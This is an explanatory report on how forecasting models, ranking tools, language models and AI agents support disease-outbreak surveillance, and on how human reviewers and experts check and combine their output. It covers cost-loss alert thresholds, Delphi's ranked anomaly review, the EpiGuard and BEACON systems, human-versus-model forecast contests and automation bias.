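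The rule can give two agencies different thresholds for the same forecast. For example, two districts might each face a 25% chance of a dengue outbreak in which spraying would avert $50,000 in illness and hospital costs. One district can send out its own spray teams for $5,000, so its threshold is 10%. The other has to hire a contractor for $20,000, so its threshold is 40%. Spraying averts an expected $12,500 in each district, which justifies the cost in the first but not in the second. An agency can also use this reasoning to set several thresholds of its own, such as a low one for extra testing and a high one for clearing hospital beds. Blomster (2026) uses the ratio to assess influenza forecasts and defines the event as growth in illness beyond a chosen level.

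An official who receives only an alert, without a probability, can still use the rule. With the Yogyakarta figures, the chance of a high-risk month is 69% after an alert and 14% without one. The alert therefore changes the decision only for measures that cost between 14% and 69% of the loss they would avert. Cheaper measures are worth taking every month, and more expensive ones are not worth taking even after an alert. Where 10% of months are high-risk, the range is about 3% to 27%.

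The difficult part is estimating A, which requires evidence on how well the measure works and a value for the illness and death avoided. Reasonable people disagree about that value. The rule also adds up costs and benefits without regard to who bears them, and the residents who object to insecticide may not be the people spraying protects. Finally, the rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If outbreaks follow only 5% of forecasts of a 25% chance, even the district with its own teams would lose money by spraying.

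People may stop responding to public warnings after false alarms, and Roulston and Smith extend the rule to allow for this. In their simplest version, the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold t, and all forecast probabilities are equally common. If acting costs almost nothing, the loss averted is proportional to t × (1 − t²), where the first factor is compliance and the second is the share of events that the warnings cover. The product is largest at t = 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the ordinary rule would put the threshold near zero.

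That figure depends on an assumed link between false alarms and compliance, and Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the real link is poorly understood. In their calculations, raising the threshold also saves less than 5% when high probabilities are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. An agency that wants to allow for lost trust therefore needs evidence on how its own public responds to false alarms.

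### Lead time against false alarms

Waiting for more data usually makes an alert more reliable but leaves less time to act. The hybrid system mentioned earlier, which had a median lead time of 9.3 days, illustrates this trade-off. In *An Open-Source Data Driven Hybrid Modeling System for Infectious Disease Surveillance*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues combined official reports with search queries, social media, travel, weather and genetic data. They piloted the system in China on COVID-19 and on severe fever with thrombocytopenia syndrome, a tick-borne disease.

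The alert threshold was chosen so that at least 70% of alerts would be correct. The system caught 30 of 36 officially confirmed events and issued nine false alerts, for a sensitivity of 83.3% and a positive predictive value of 76.9%. With only 36 events, the 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from about 68% to 92%. Most of the false alerts came from brief anomalies. Waiting another week before alerting might have prevented many of them, but it would have used up most of the lead time.

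The median lead time of 9.3 days runs from the alert to official confirmation, not to the start or peak of the outbreak, so slower laboratories would lengthen it even if the system did not improve. The median excludes the six missed events, which had no warning. Of the 30 events caught, the published timeline shows a lead of one week for 20, two weeks for six and zero weeks for four.

It is also unclear which events the researchers counted. The timeline runs from 2015 to 2024, but the case data shown for the tick-borne disease end in 2015, and COVID-19 appeared only in late 2019. Zhang and colleagues call for evaluation at more sites and note that the threshold will need recalibration.

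Other systems have different lead times. Costa and colleagues list one to two weeks for a CDC system that detects recent anomalies and one to six weeks for a WHO system that also uses weather data. Colón-González and colleagues forecast dengue in Vietnam up to six months ahead. At one to three months, their forecasts were only slightly more accurate than a baseline that predicted the same incidence every month, but they detected 69% of outbreaks, compared with 54.5% for the baseline. Detection rates are useful only alongside false alarm rates, because a system that issued an alert every month would detect every outbreak.

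### Rationing heat alerts

One alert can also reduce the value of the next. A town can afford to open its cooling centres only a limited number of times each summer, and residents who have heard a heat warning four days running may ignore the fifth. Considine, Nethery and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give each US county a fixed number of alerts per summer. Issuing an alert today then leaves one fewer for later, when it might be more useful, so the best threshold for issuing one is higher when few alerts remain and much of the summer is left.

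In reinforcement learning, software tries out decisions, receives a score for each and learns which ones score well. Here it was trained in a simulation that combined real weather from 2006 to 2016 with a statistical model of hospital admissions among people on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for those over 65. The model estimates admissions with and without an alert. Each day's inputs included the heat, the date, recent alerts and the number of alerts left. The researchers tested the resulting alert policies in 30 counties, using three years of weather data not used in training. Each policy was allowed the same number of alerts as the National Weather Service had issued.

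All four standard learning methods did worse than the Weather Service because they did not save enough alerts for later in the summer. They did better than the Weather Service once the researchers allowed alerts only on very hot days, defined by a cut-off for each county. The best method also issued shorter runs of consecutive alerts. But a much simpler rule, which issued an alert on every day above the county's cut-off until the alerts ran out, achieved about 70% of the best method's median gain and varied less between counties. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from a well-chosen cut-off.

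The health benefit is uncertain. Considine and colleagues estimate that the best method would prevent 222 hospital admissions a year across the country, but the 95% interval runs from 491 additional admissions to 1,131 fewer. The estimate also excludes heat stroke, for which earlier research found more admissions on alert days, possibly because alerts make people more likely to seek care. The statistical model assumes that an extra alert never does harm in itself, so the simulation could not have revealed such harm.

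The best method also relies on chance, giving a probability of issuing an alert each day and then drawing at random to decide. When the researchers made it always take the likelier option, it did worse than the Weather Service. A public agency would find it hard to defend a heat warning that depended on a random draw, but Considine and colleagues suggest that human forecasters could use the probability as advice. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies language models to the same rationing problem and trains them to both make and explain decisions.

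## How epidemiologists review what the machine flags

An officer who covers one district can telephone the clinics about every alert, but the number of alerts grows with the number of data series the software checks, and a national unit may not have time even to read them all. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 American account of 35,000 statistical alerts a week. At two minutes each, reading them would take 29 people working full time, not counting any calls to clinics.

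Joshi and colleagues watched how reviewers work at Delphi, their research group at Carnegie Mellon University, which collects US health data for officials, modellers and journalists. A reviewer looks for a number that differs from what the data normally show, such as a jump in one county's hospital admissions. The reviewer then compares it with nearby counties and related figures, and considers whether something other than illness explains it. For example, a new rule on how hospitals record admissions can cause a jump that looks just like an outbreak. If the change still seems important, as a health event or as a fault in the data, the reviewer records it for the people who use the data. The reviewer then decides whether to go on to the next number or stop for the day.

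This sorting comes before the verification described earlier, in which district staff ask what happened. A reviewer at a desk can tell that a number is unusual and worth a phone call, but usually cannot confirm that people are ill.

### Why reviewers gave up on alerts

Delphi first tried conventional alerts. Its software calculated how many standard deviations each new value was from the recent average (its z-score) and issued an alert when the score was too high. This produced tens of thousands of alerts a day.

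Delphi now monitors up to five million data points a day. If it flagged every value more than three standard deviations from the average, it would produce up to about 13,500 alerts on a day when nothing unusual had happened, because about 0.27% of values in a normal distribution fall that far from the average by chance. Real health data have gaps and late corrections, which add more. A higher threshold would shorten the list, but the right level differs between series and changes whenever reporting changes, and nobody can keep adjusting thresholds for millions of series by hand.

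The team also tried grouping related alerts, usually by indicator, so that reviewers would see one item per group. This hid important events, because nobody knew in advance which grouping would reveal them. The team could not group case alerts with death alerts either, because deaths usually lag behind cases.

Reviewers also had no good way to decide when to stop reading alerts. A value just above its threshold and a value far above it each produced one alert. When the first few dozen were uninteresting, reviewers couldn't tell whether little was happening in the country or the thresholds were wrong. They abandoned the alerts and went back to browsing charts, choosing where to look based on intuition or news reports. They found one or two events per session this way and missed others, especially in small regions and in indicators that did not appear first on the screen.

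Other agencies also have more information than they can easily handle. *Epidemic intelligence in Europe*, based on interviews with 33 practitioners in national public health agencies, describes vast and growing amounts of data on outbreaks and possible threats. Vom Felde genannt Imbusch, Vietor and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Outbreak Detection Systems in the EU* that information on how national institutes use software to find outbreaks in such data remains limited.

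### Delphi's ranking system

Delphi replaced the alerts with a ranked list. Each day the software scores every new data point by how far it deviates from what the reviewers and engineers have defined as normal, and puts the most unusual series at the top. A county that usually reports about 20 admissions and now reports 60 would rank above a city that goes from 2,000 to 2,100, if the city's count often varies that much. Reviewers work down the list for as long as the items seem worth their time. They have no threshold to adjust, and if even the top scores are low, little unusual has probably happened that day.

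The reviewer can open each row to see a map and a chart, and can add figures for the state, neighbouring counties or smaller areas within the region. If admissions rose on the same day in every county in the state, a change in reporting is a likely explanation. The reviewer then records the type of event, its severity (low, medium or high) and whether the flagged data point was its source.

Reviewers can also combine several events into what the team calls a meta-event. For example, one reviewer noted that several counties in Puerto Rico were having repeated spikes of respiratory illness that month. That observation is more useful to an official than a list of separate spikes.

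The team ruled out a fully automatic system from the start. Software may need several days to adapt to a change in how data are reported, but a person who has heard about the change can allow for it immediately. Delphi's users also worried about liability and wanted a person to verify every output.

### How much faster the reviewers became

The researchers registered their evaluation plan publicly before they began, which makes it harder to choose favourable measures afterwards. They then observed the reviewers for three months while adding three features one at a time, with three to four weeks for each. The first was a set of filters for place, indicator and data provider. The second was a set of overview panels that combined the past week's scores by region and by indicator. The third was a coloured strip showing how a series' scores had changed as providers revised their data.

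The team compared the result with the earlier practice of browsing charts by hand and with an earlier version of the ranking that showed only the charts of the top series.

| | Browsing by hand | Bare ranking | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Period of use** | 120 weeks | 30 weeks | 3-month evaluation |
| **Events recorded per minute, relative to browsing** | 1 | about 10 | 54 |
| **Meta-events recorded** | 0 | 2 | more than 2 |
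| **Later corrections to records** | frequent | at least 3 | 0 |

Reviewers recorded up to 49 events in a session with the full system, compared with one or two when browsing. The figure for the bare ranking in the table is approximate because Joshi and colleagues describe the full system as five times faster in one place and six times faster in another. With either number, the bare ranking alone provided a large part of the gain.

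The 54-fold gain is relative to browsing by hand, because the reviewers had already given up on alerts, though the paper's abstract presents it as a comparison with traditional alert-based methods. Some of the gain came from faster clerical work. One reviewer recalled spending a good deal of time scrolling, sorting and documenting under the earlier approaches, and the new system made all of that quicker. The recorded events include faults in the data as well as signs of disease, so the figure does not mean that Delphi found outbreaks 54 times faster.

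Reviewers also spent more time on each row as the team added features. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper analysis, and one reviewer reported having more time for the points of interest. But the increase could also come from having more to read in each row.

The evidence on correctness is weaker than the evidence on speed. The absence of later corrections could mean that the reviewers made fewer mistakes, or that people who record 49 events in a session rarely recheck them. The team re-examined the meta-events and found that they matched notable public health events. It did not report what share of the individual events were correct or count the outbreaks that the system missed.

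There were only three reviewers, and two of them were on the team that built the system. The features were added one after another, so the effect of each can't be separated from the reviewers' growing experience or from changes in the data that month. Nobody used the old tool over the same three months for comparison. Still, practice alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large, and the reviewers voluntarily kept using the system after the study. A health agency could reasonably expect a ranked list to save its reviewers a lot of time, but it should not count on a factor of 54.

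### Language models that read outbreak reports

Event-based surveillance starts from text rather than the numbers that Delphi's system uses. The first task is to turn each report into a record of the disease, country, date and number of cases, so that reviewers can sort and compare reports. The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), has been testing language models for this.

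*Epidemic Information Extraction for Event-Based Surveillance using Large Language Models* (Consoli, Markov and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on 171 samples from WHO's Disease Outbreak News and from ProMED, a service in which specialists report and comment on outbreaks. Experts had already marked the correct answers. The researchers compared the models with EpiTator, an older program that finds all the diseases, places and dates in a text and keeps the most frequently mentioned of each. That rule can fail, for example, when a report of a new cholera outbreak keeps referring to an earlier one in another country.

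GPT-4 performed best overall. Two of the open models did worse than EpiTator, but the other models beat it by a wide margin. Three worked examples improved GPT-4's results on some tasks but not all. The researchers also had three open models vote on each answer, and this ensemble performed almost as well as the commercial models. They considered the ensemble, unlike the commercial models, cheap enough to run on the full archive of about 70,000 documents.

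The test is more favourable than everyday use would be. Specialists had written or edited all the texts, while a surveillance unit also has to deal with rumours and careless news stories. The researchers chose the three voting models because they had done best on the same 171 samples, which inflates the ensemble's score. The scoring distinguishes samples that contain a piece of information from samples that don't, but it is unclear from the description whether a model that named the wrong disease would have lost marks. This matters because a wrong answer, such as a case count of 1,200 instead of 120, is worse for a reviewer than a blank. All seven models are now several generations old, so their ranking is a poor guide to what current models can do.

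The same group has since moved from single records to a searchable archive. *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph* (2025) uses several language models to turn WHO's Disease Outbreak News into a network of linked facts. A reviewer with a new report of an unusual disease could look up where and when the disease had appeared before, without reading thousands of notices.

The Joint Research Centre's *The Digital Health Perspectives*, which the group published in July 2026, extends the work to reports from EIOS, the WHO platform that scans public sources. It describes models trained further for this task and prototypes that look up outbreak reports and combine them into a connected account of a health threat. It also warns that language models invent facts, adapt slowly to new knowledge and reach their answers in ways that users can't inspect, and it leaves final responsibility with people. A month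 later, the Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) called the research exploratory and credited AI with putting together scattered outbreak information faster than manual review.

A summary saves time only if checking it takes less time than reading the original reports. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to read five reports and one minute to read a summary of them. If the reviewer has to reopen all five reports to confirm the case counts, the summary has added a minute. If each figure links to the sentence it came from, the reviewer may be able to check them all in two or three minutes. An agency buying such a tool should ask for error rates on each field, because a wrong case count is more likely to change the response than a wrong date.

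Some published figures that look like error rates measure something else. *EpiGIS pro*, which describes a platform for extracting disease events from news articles, reports a success rate of 92.4% and complete data in all core fields, but a complete record can still name the wrong country. If "success" means only that the software produced a usable record, the figure does not show how many records were correct.

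### Who does what in working systems

In EIOS, national teams decide which of the software's findings deserve attention. The JRC's tools would process those findings before they reach the analyst, who would see extracted facts as well as a list of articles.

BEACON, which Boston University and HealthMap launched in April 2025, automates more of the work. According to *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good* (2026), an overview by a staff member of Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control, BEACON uses several AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out a task in steps. They extract the key facts from a report, assess the credibility of its source and the severity and urgency of the event, and draft an outbreak report. The underlying model had extra training on text in 31 languages about 16 priority pathogens. Editors review and expand every draft before publication.

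By the test suggested earlier, BEACON informs a person, because nothing is published if the editors are absent. But the editors start from a draft that already contains a judgement about credibility and severity, and reviewing it is a different job from reading the source and forming that judgement themselves. The overview recommends BEACON highly but doesn't report how often editors reject a draft or change its assessment. Readers could learn a good deal from those two numbers about what the review adds. If editors changed almost nothing, either the drafts would be excellent or the editors would be showing automation bias, and only a separate check of the drafts could distinguish the two.

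ECDC's *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026) describes Epi+, a multilingual, event-based European system that nine pilot countries are due to receive in 2027. In November 2026, ECDC and Italy's national health institute trained 40 national epidemiologists and technical experts in Rome. Training people before the launch is sensible because the platform is meant to help countries assess threats as well as detect them.

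In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), Etien Luc Koua of WHO's African office credits epidemic intelligence with cutting the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. But epidemic intelligence covers all the work of gathering and assessing information about threats, including the work people do, so the figure does not show how much of the gain came from AI.

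### Agents that do more of the chain

Several recent proposals would let AI agents go beyond reading and drafting. *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* (Yang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for surveillance, risk evaluation, early warning and decision support, and illustrates it with an invented outbreak that spreads from poultry to people.

A surveillance agent detects a cluster of social media posts about severe coughs and dying poultry in one province, and finds an unidentified virus in wastewater data from the same place. A second agent looks up the population's immunity and the number of free intensive-care beds, then runs a simulation. It estimates that each infected person could soon infect more than 2.5 others, and rates the event as high risk. A third agent drafts a technical alert for the local disease control centre and a plain-language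 notice for community health workers. The last agent ranks the possible measures, putting closing the district's live poultry markets first, and cites the protocols that support them.

In this scenario, someone must verify the drafts before they are used, and officials choose among the measures. Yang and colleagues describe human review as a legal and safety requirement before anyone acts on a recommendation. Elsewhere they give people a smaller role, letting agents issue graded alerts at set probabilities and notify field staff, and they expect agents to gain autonomy as confidence in them grows. An agency that adopted the framework would have to decide which role to give people.

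No one has tested the framework. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which individual detection tools gave warnings about five to eight days earlier than traditional methods, but those studies did not measure how a chain of agents performs when each one relies on the last. If the surveillance agent misclassifies a chicken-farm fire as disease, the recommended market closure could be wrong even if the simulation has no errors.

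The proposal is more useful on what could go wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that analysts will learn to ignore alerts if too many are weak, and that analysts who rely on agents for years may lose the ability to interpret raw data. They recommend regular exercises in which staff work without the agents. They also describe circular reporting, in which one agent's output appears online and another agent counts it as new evidence. They propose testing the agents by running them alongside the existing system without releasing their alerts. Past outbreaks are a poor test because a language model may have been trained on reports of the outcome.

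*ARIES* (2026) describes a system of agents that answer users' questions about outbreaks, using current information from official sources to reduce the risk of invented facts. According to the overview *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good*, a manager agent coordinates three others that play a medical scientist, a data analyst and a WHO intelligence officer. The overview suggests that this arrangement can work faster than a human epidemiologist and check sources against each other better. The overview's only accuracy figure, a precision of 90.2% on COVID-19 and mpox data, comes from the work that inspired *ARIES*.

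*EpiGuard*, the October 2026 platform that chooses among forecasting models, is the most automated. It monitors eight official data sources, including the US and Chinese disease control centres, and collects new figures as they appear. It then makes a forecast for a given disease and place, assigns one of four risk levels and writes a report with recommended actions. The paper describes no step where a person approves the risk level or the report.

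When there is enough past data, fixed rules set the level. It is CRITICAL if the latest count is at or above the 90th percentile of past counts, or if the forecast exceeds the highest count on record. It is WARNING if the latest count is at or above the 75th percentile or the forecast reaches the 90th percentile. It is WATCH if the latest count is at or above the median or the forecast is rising. Anything else is OK. When there is little or no past data, a language model chooses the level from whatever official information it can find.

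These rules could bring back the alert overload that drove Delphi's reviewers away. In a series with no long-term trend, the latest count reaches the 90th percentile in about one week in ten and the 75th in about one in four. For 50 diseases in one country, that means about a dozen reports a week at WARNING or above, five of them CRITICAL, not counting any triggered by forecasts.

Rare diseases are a bigger problem. If a place has no cases in more than nine weeks out of ten, the 90th percentile of its past counts is zero. A week with no cases is then "at or above" the 90th percentile, so the published rule labels it CRITICAL. *EpiGuard* discusses measles in Oklahoma, where 74 weeks had passed without a case. Unless the software treats zeros separately, reviewers would soon learn to ignore the label.

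The researchers tested four-week forecasts for five series of test-positivity rates from China and ten diseases in the United States, but not the risk levels, reports or recommended actions. *EpiGuard* did 9.7% and 14.0% better than the next-best system. The benefit of letting an agent pick the model is less clear. One fixed forecasting model was slightly more accurate than the full system on both error measures for the Chinese data, and another was better on one measure for the US data. However, an agency would not have known in advance which fixed model to use.

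Before *EpiGuard* issues a report, software checks that every required field is present, that the risk level is one of the four allowed, and that the report fits the data behind it. When a report passes, the platform saves the steps that produced it and reuses them for later reports on the same disease and place. These checks catch missing or inconsistent entries, but a complete and consistent report can still be wrong about the situation. Without a human reviewer, the steps that produced such a report could become the standard procedure.

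### What the reviewer never sees

One objection to all these systems is that reviewers can only judge what the software shows them. No one reviews an outbreak ranked 4,000th, or one reported in an article that a language model has marked as irrelevant, so even a careful reviewer may never learn of it.

The objection is right, but it also applies to the alternatives. When Delphi's reviewers browsed by hand, they saw very little, and what they saw depended on the news and the layout of the screen. The ranking at least scores every series, as some of Delphi's users had asked, because they worried that their regions would go unexamined. On the evidence so far, reviewers see more with a ranked list than without one.

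Ranking changes the kind of event that reviewers miss. When they browse by intuition, they miss events haphazardly, and a colleague with different habits may find them the next day. When they all rely on a ranking, they miss the same kind of event every day. Delphi's method scores each series separately, so a slight rise in fifty counties at once might not put any of them near the top. The overview panels combine scores across regions and may reveal such a pattern, but the evaluation did not test whether they do.

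The proposal by Yang and colleagues makes this problem worse in one respect. To reduce false alarms, their surveillance agent would alert experts only when several indicators agree. The health volunteer who phones about several sick adults in one village is a single source. If the village has no wastewater testing and few people there post online, nothing else will confirm the call, and the agent would hold back the report that event-based surveillance exists to catch. It would be safer to alert experts to a credible report from a person without waiting for confirmation, and to require confirmation only for weak automated signals.

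Reviewer feedback does not solve the problem either. Delphi's team adjusts its method about once a month, partly in response to what reviewers record. From those records, the team can learn that the software ranked a dull series too high, but rarely that it ranked an important one too low, because the reviewers never opened it.

Checking a random sample of low-ranked series would help, but it takes many checks. Suppose reviewers opened 50 of these series a day and found no missed events in 60 days. After those 3,000 checks, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 low-ranked series contained a missed event. With a million series, the system could still be missing about a thousand events a day.

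It takes less work to start from outbreaks that the agency learned about in some other way, such as a doctor's phone call or an official notice. For each one, the team can look up where the software ranked the relevant series in the days before. If the series was ranked 4,000th, the ranking needs to be improved. If no series had changed at all, no ranking would have found the outbreak, and the agency needs better data from that place.

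## When expert judgement improves on a model and when it does not

A reviewer who sees the right alert can still misjudge it. One argument for keeping a person in charge is that people and AI together do better than either alone, because software can process more data and people know things the data leave out. Experiments support this claim only under certain conditions.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 that measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well people did with AI. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (measured as Hedges' g), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone.

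Whether combining people with an AI helped depended on which performed better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One research team used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone.

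If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, these figures imply that participants picked the right side in about 86% of their disagreements with the AI over birds, but only 60% of those over reviews. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of the disagreements over reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

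The experiments varied widely and used AI systems that are now old, so an agency can't apply the averages directly. But it can ask whether its epidemiologists or its models forecast a given disease better on their own.

### People against epidemic models

In *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*, Farrow, Brooks and colleagues (2017) asked volunteers, ranging from epidemiologists to laypeople, to forecast the US influenza season. There were 48 participants in 2014–15 and 23 in 2015–16. Each week they saw a chart of the share of patients with flu-like illness so far and drew the rest of the season's line by hand, for the country and each of its ten health regions. The group's forecast was the median of these lines, which the researchers compared with the forecasts of two statistical systems in each season.

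Each forecast received two scores, one for the error of its central value and a log score based on the probability it gave to a range around the true value. A forecast that gave this range a 63% probability has a log score of −ln(0.63), or 0.46, and lower is better. For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the group had a smaller error than each statistical system more often than not, and its log score was as good or better. For the timing and height of the season's peak, the statistical systems almost always had the better log score.

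This may be partly because the group's uncertainty was calculated from how much the volunteers' lines differed, as nobody could enter a range. If they all think next week will probably look like this week, their lines agree and the forecast looks far more certain than any of them feels.

The same team also asked 12 experts to forecast the spread of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease then new to the Americas, in 55 countries and territories. Even one week ahead, fewer than a third of the forecasts were within 10% of the reported count. Ten weeks ahead, more than half were off by over 50%. The group finished in the top quarter of the official challenge but not among its six winners. Farrow and colleagues conclude that their method works best for regularly recurring events with plenty of past data. Models also do best under those conditions, so the result is a reason not to assume that experts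 can make up for a model's weaknesses when a disease is new.

*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar contest, which ran for 21 weeks from October 2020. Participants forecast weekly reported cases and deaths in each country one to four weeks ahead, and this time they gave a full range for each forecast. The researchers averaged these forecasts, calculated the weighted interval score (WIS) of the result, and divided it by the score of an ensemble of other teams' models. A figure below 1 means the averaged human forecast did better than the ensemble.

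| Forecast two weeks ahead | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Ensemble of other teams' models** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Average of human forecasts** | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| **Model that continues the current rate of spread** | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| **Model that derives deaths from earlier cases** | – | 1.22 |

Human forecasters did 11% better than the model ensemble on cases and 26% worse on deaths. No forecast predicted the November downturn in German cases, but people adapted to it fastest, perhaps because they knew that Germany had announced a partial lockdown on 2 November and tightened its testing criteria on 11 November. Less testing reduces reported cases even if infections stay the same, and a model based only on case counts can't distinguish that from a real decline. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, and a model can calculate the effect of that delay better than people can guess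 it.

The human forecasters were also badly overconfident. Their 90% intervals contained only 55% of the actual case counts two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. The group was small, with 32 participants, 17 of whom called themselves experts. A typical forecast combined six people's answers, and only two people, both of whom co-wrote the study, took part every week.

Pooling seems to account for much of human forecasters' success. Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, asked 562 volunteers 61 questions about 19 diseases, and the pooled forecast beat every individual. Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*, report that pooled human forecasts often outperformed computational models. A single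 duty officer who overrules a model can't count on the same advantage. The models have also improved since these contests. In 2025–26, AI-written ensembles matched or beat the CDC hubs.

### Combining the two forecasts

An agency can take a weighted average of a person's forecast and a model's, with weights that add up to 1. In the earlier example, the model forecast 90 dengue cases with a range from 50 to 160. Suppose the officer, who knows that one clinic sent in its forms late, expects 60 cases with a range from 40 to 90.

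| | Low end | Central forecast | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model (weight 0.7)** | 50 | 90 | 160 |
| **Officer (weight 0.3)** | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| **Weighted average** | 47 | 81 | 139 |

In one example, a model forecasts 90 cases and a district officer forecasts 60. A weighted average that gives the officer's forecast 30% of the weight is 81. If 80 cases follow, the average is off by only 1, while the model is off by 10 and the officer by 20. If 100 cases follow, the average is off by 19, and the model alone would have been better. Averaging helps most when the two forecasts err in opposite directions. It also lets the officer disagree without cancelling the alert, because the district's threshold is 70 and the average would fall below it only if the officer's weight were more than two-thirds.

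In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) averaged forecasts in this way, one point of the range at a time. They combined forecasts of weekly US COVID-19 cases and deaths from 46 computational models with those from 391 members of two forecasting websites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, collected in six monthly surveys in the first half of 2021. Adding people's forecasts improved the predictions of cases but mostly made no difference to those of deaths or made them worse, the same split as in Germany and Poland.

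The gain on cases is uncertain. People skipped most of the surveys, so the researchers tried several ways of filling in the missing forecasts. The best method lowered the average WIS by about 8,600 cases. With equal weights and no filled-in forecasts, the reduction was about 2,800, which the researchers describe as similar performance. With only six case forecasts to score, at least one method was likely to look good by chance. The surveys also covered a period when cases and deaths were mostly falling.

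A second approach feeds people's forecasts into the model as if they were data. McAndrew, Lechmanik and colleagues (2024), in *Chimeric Forecasting*, used it for US influenza in 2023–24. On Metaculus, 25 people forecast when hospital admissions would peak in ten populous states and how high the peak would be. The researchers fitted a model of influenza transmission twice, once to admissions alone and once to admissions and the human forecasts. Adding the human forecasts improved predictions for more than four weeks ahead but, near the peak, worsened those for one to four weeks ahead.

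Early in a season, admissions data give little information about how many people can still catch the disease, and the model tended to overestimate that number. When it did, it forecast explosive growth. Human forecasters expected a more ordinary peak, and their forecasts pulled the model's forecasts down. This improved accuracy overall but reduced it during the few weeks when growth was explosive.

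The two influenza studies compared people with different kinds of model, which helps explain why people did best at short range in the first and were most useful at long range in the second. The statistical systems in 2014–16 drew on past seasons, so they already included information about the shape of an ordinary peak. The transmission model lacked that information, and people supplied it. The second study also compared the combination with a single model instead of a strong ensemble, so it doesn't show that human forecasts would improve the best available prediction.

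*A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* finds no consensus on the most accurate way to combine the two, and leaves open how much weight each should get. In the 2022 COVID-19 study, when the researchers left out people who had missed the current survey, weights based on past accuracy did about as well on cases as equal weights. An agency with a short record of past forecasts could reasonably start with equal weights. It could also vary the weights by target, for example by giving people more weight for reported cases and the model more weight for deaths.

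### Local knowledge and overdose risk in Pennsylvania

Forecasting contests score people on numerical predictions, but health officials mostly have to decide where to send help. *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic* (Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) examines how officials might use AI to make that decision. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh, built a map of overdose risk and showed it to 11 officials from three county health departments in Pennsylvania, including public health experts, medical staff and administrators.

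The model behind the map used 20 variables, mainly from the state's controlled-drug prescription records, to estimate each patient's risk of a fatal overdose within six months. The researchers averaged these estimates for each postcode area and week. In validation data, the model had an AUROC of 0.861, which means that when comparing a random patient who died of an overdose with a random patient who did not, it gave the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time.

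Officials could explore the map in advance and then discussed it in sessions of 30 to 45 minutes. They compared areas, looked at which variables drove the score and considered how they might use the map to persuade local leaders and partner organisations. Most found it better than the reports they had. One said it only highlighted areas their department already knew about. Several wanted to compare an area with the rest of the county, because they already knew their county's risk was higher than the state's.

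The officials' local knowledge was most useful in showing whom the model left out. Deaths had shifted from prescribed opioids towards illegal fentanyl and stimulants, and as one official put it, "people aren't dying for the same reason as they were 5-10 years ago." Another pointed out that people who never see a doctor may be at greater risk and don't appear in prescription records. The AUROC could not have revealed this omission, because the researchers calculated it only for people who had prescriptions. A map based on the score could therefore show an area as low-risk because few of its drug users see a doctor.

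The officials made no real decisions with the map, and nobody scored their judgements against later deaths. The study therefore shows that local experts can identify a gap in a model, but not whether they would have allocated help better by using the map, overruling it or working without it. Officials who know that the model misses fentanyl users also still don't know which neighbourhoods those users live in. To find out, the officials wanted other local data, such as police and emergency service records.

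### Automation bias and unwarranted distrust

Even a well-informed reviewer can trust a model too much or too little. Too much trust is automation bias, which leads to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes them as errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the software did not flag it. An epidemiologist makes an error of commission by sending spray teams to a district on a false alert, and an error of omission by ignoring a doctor's phone call because the screen shows no alert.

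Unwarranted distrust occurs when people reject or discount reliable output. False alarms are a common cause. But distrust is sometimes warranted. Delphi's reviewers, for example, had good reason to give up on their alerts.

The clearest measurements of automation bias come from studies of doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

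| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than how a real product performs.

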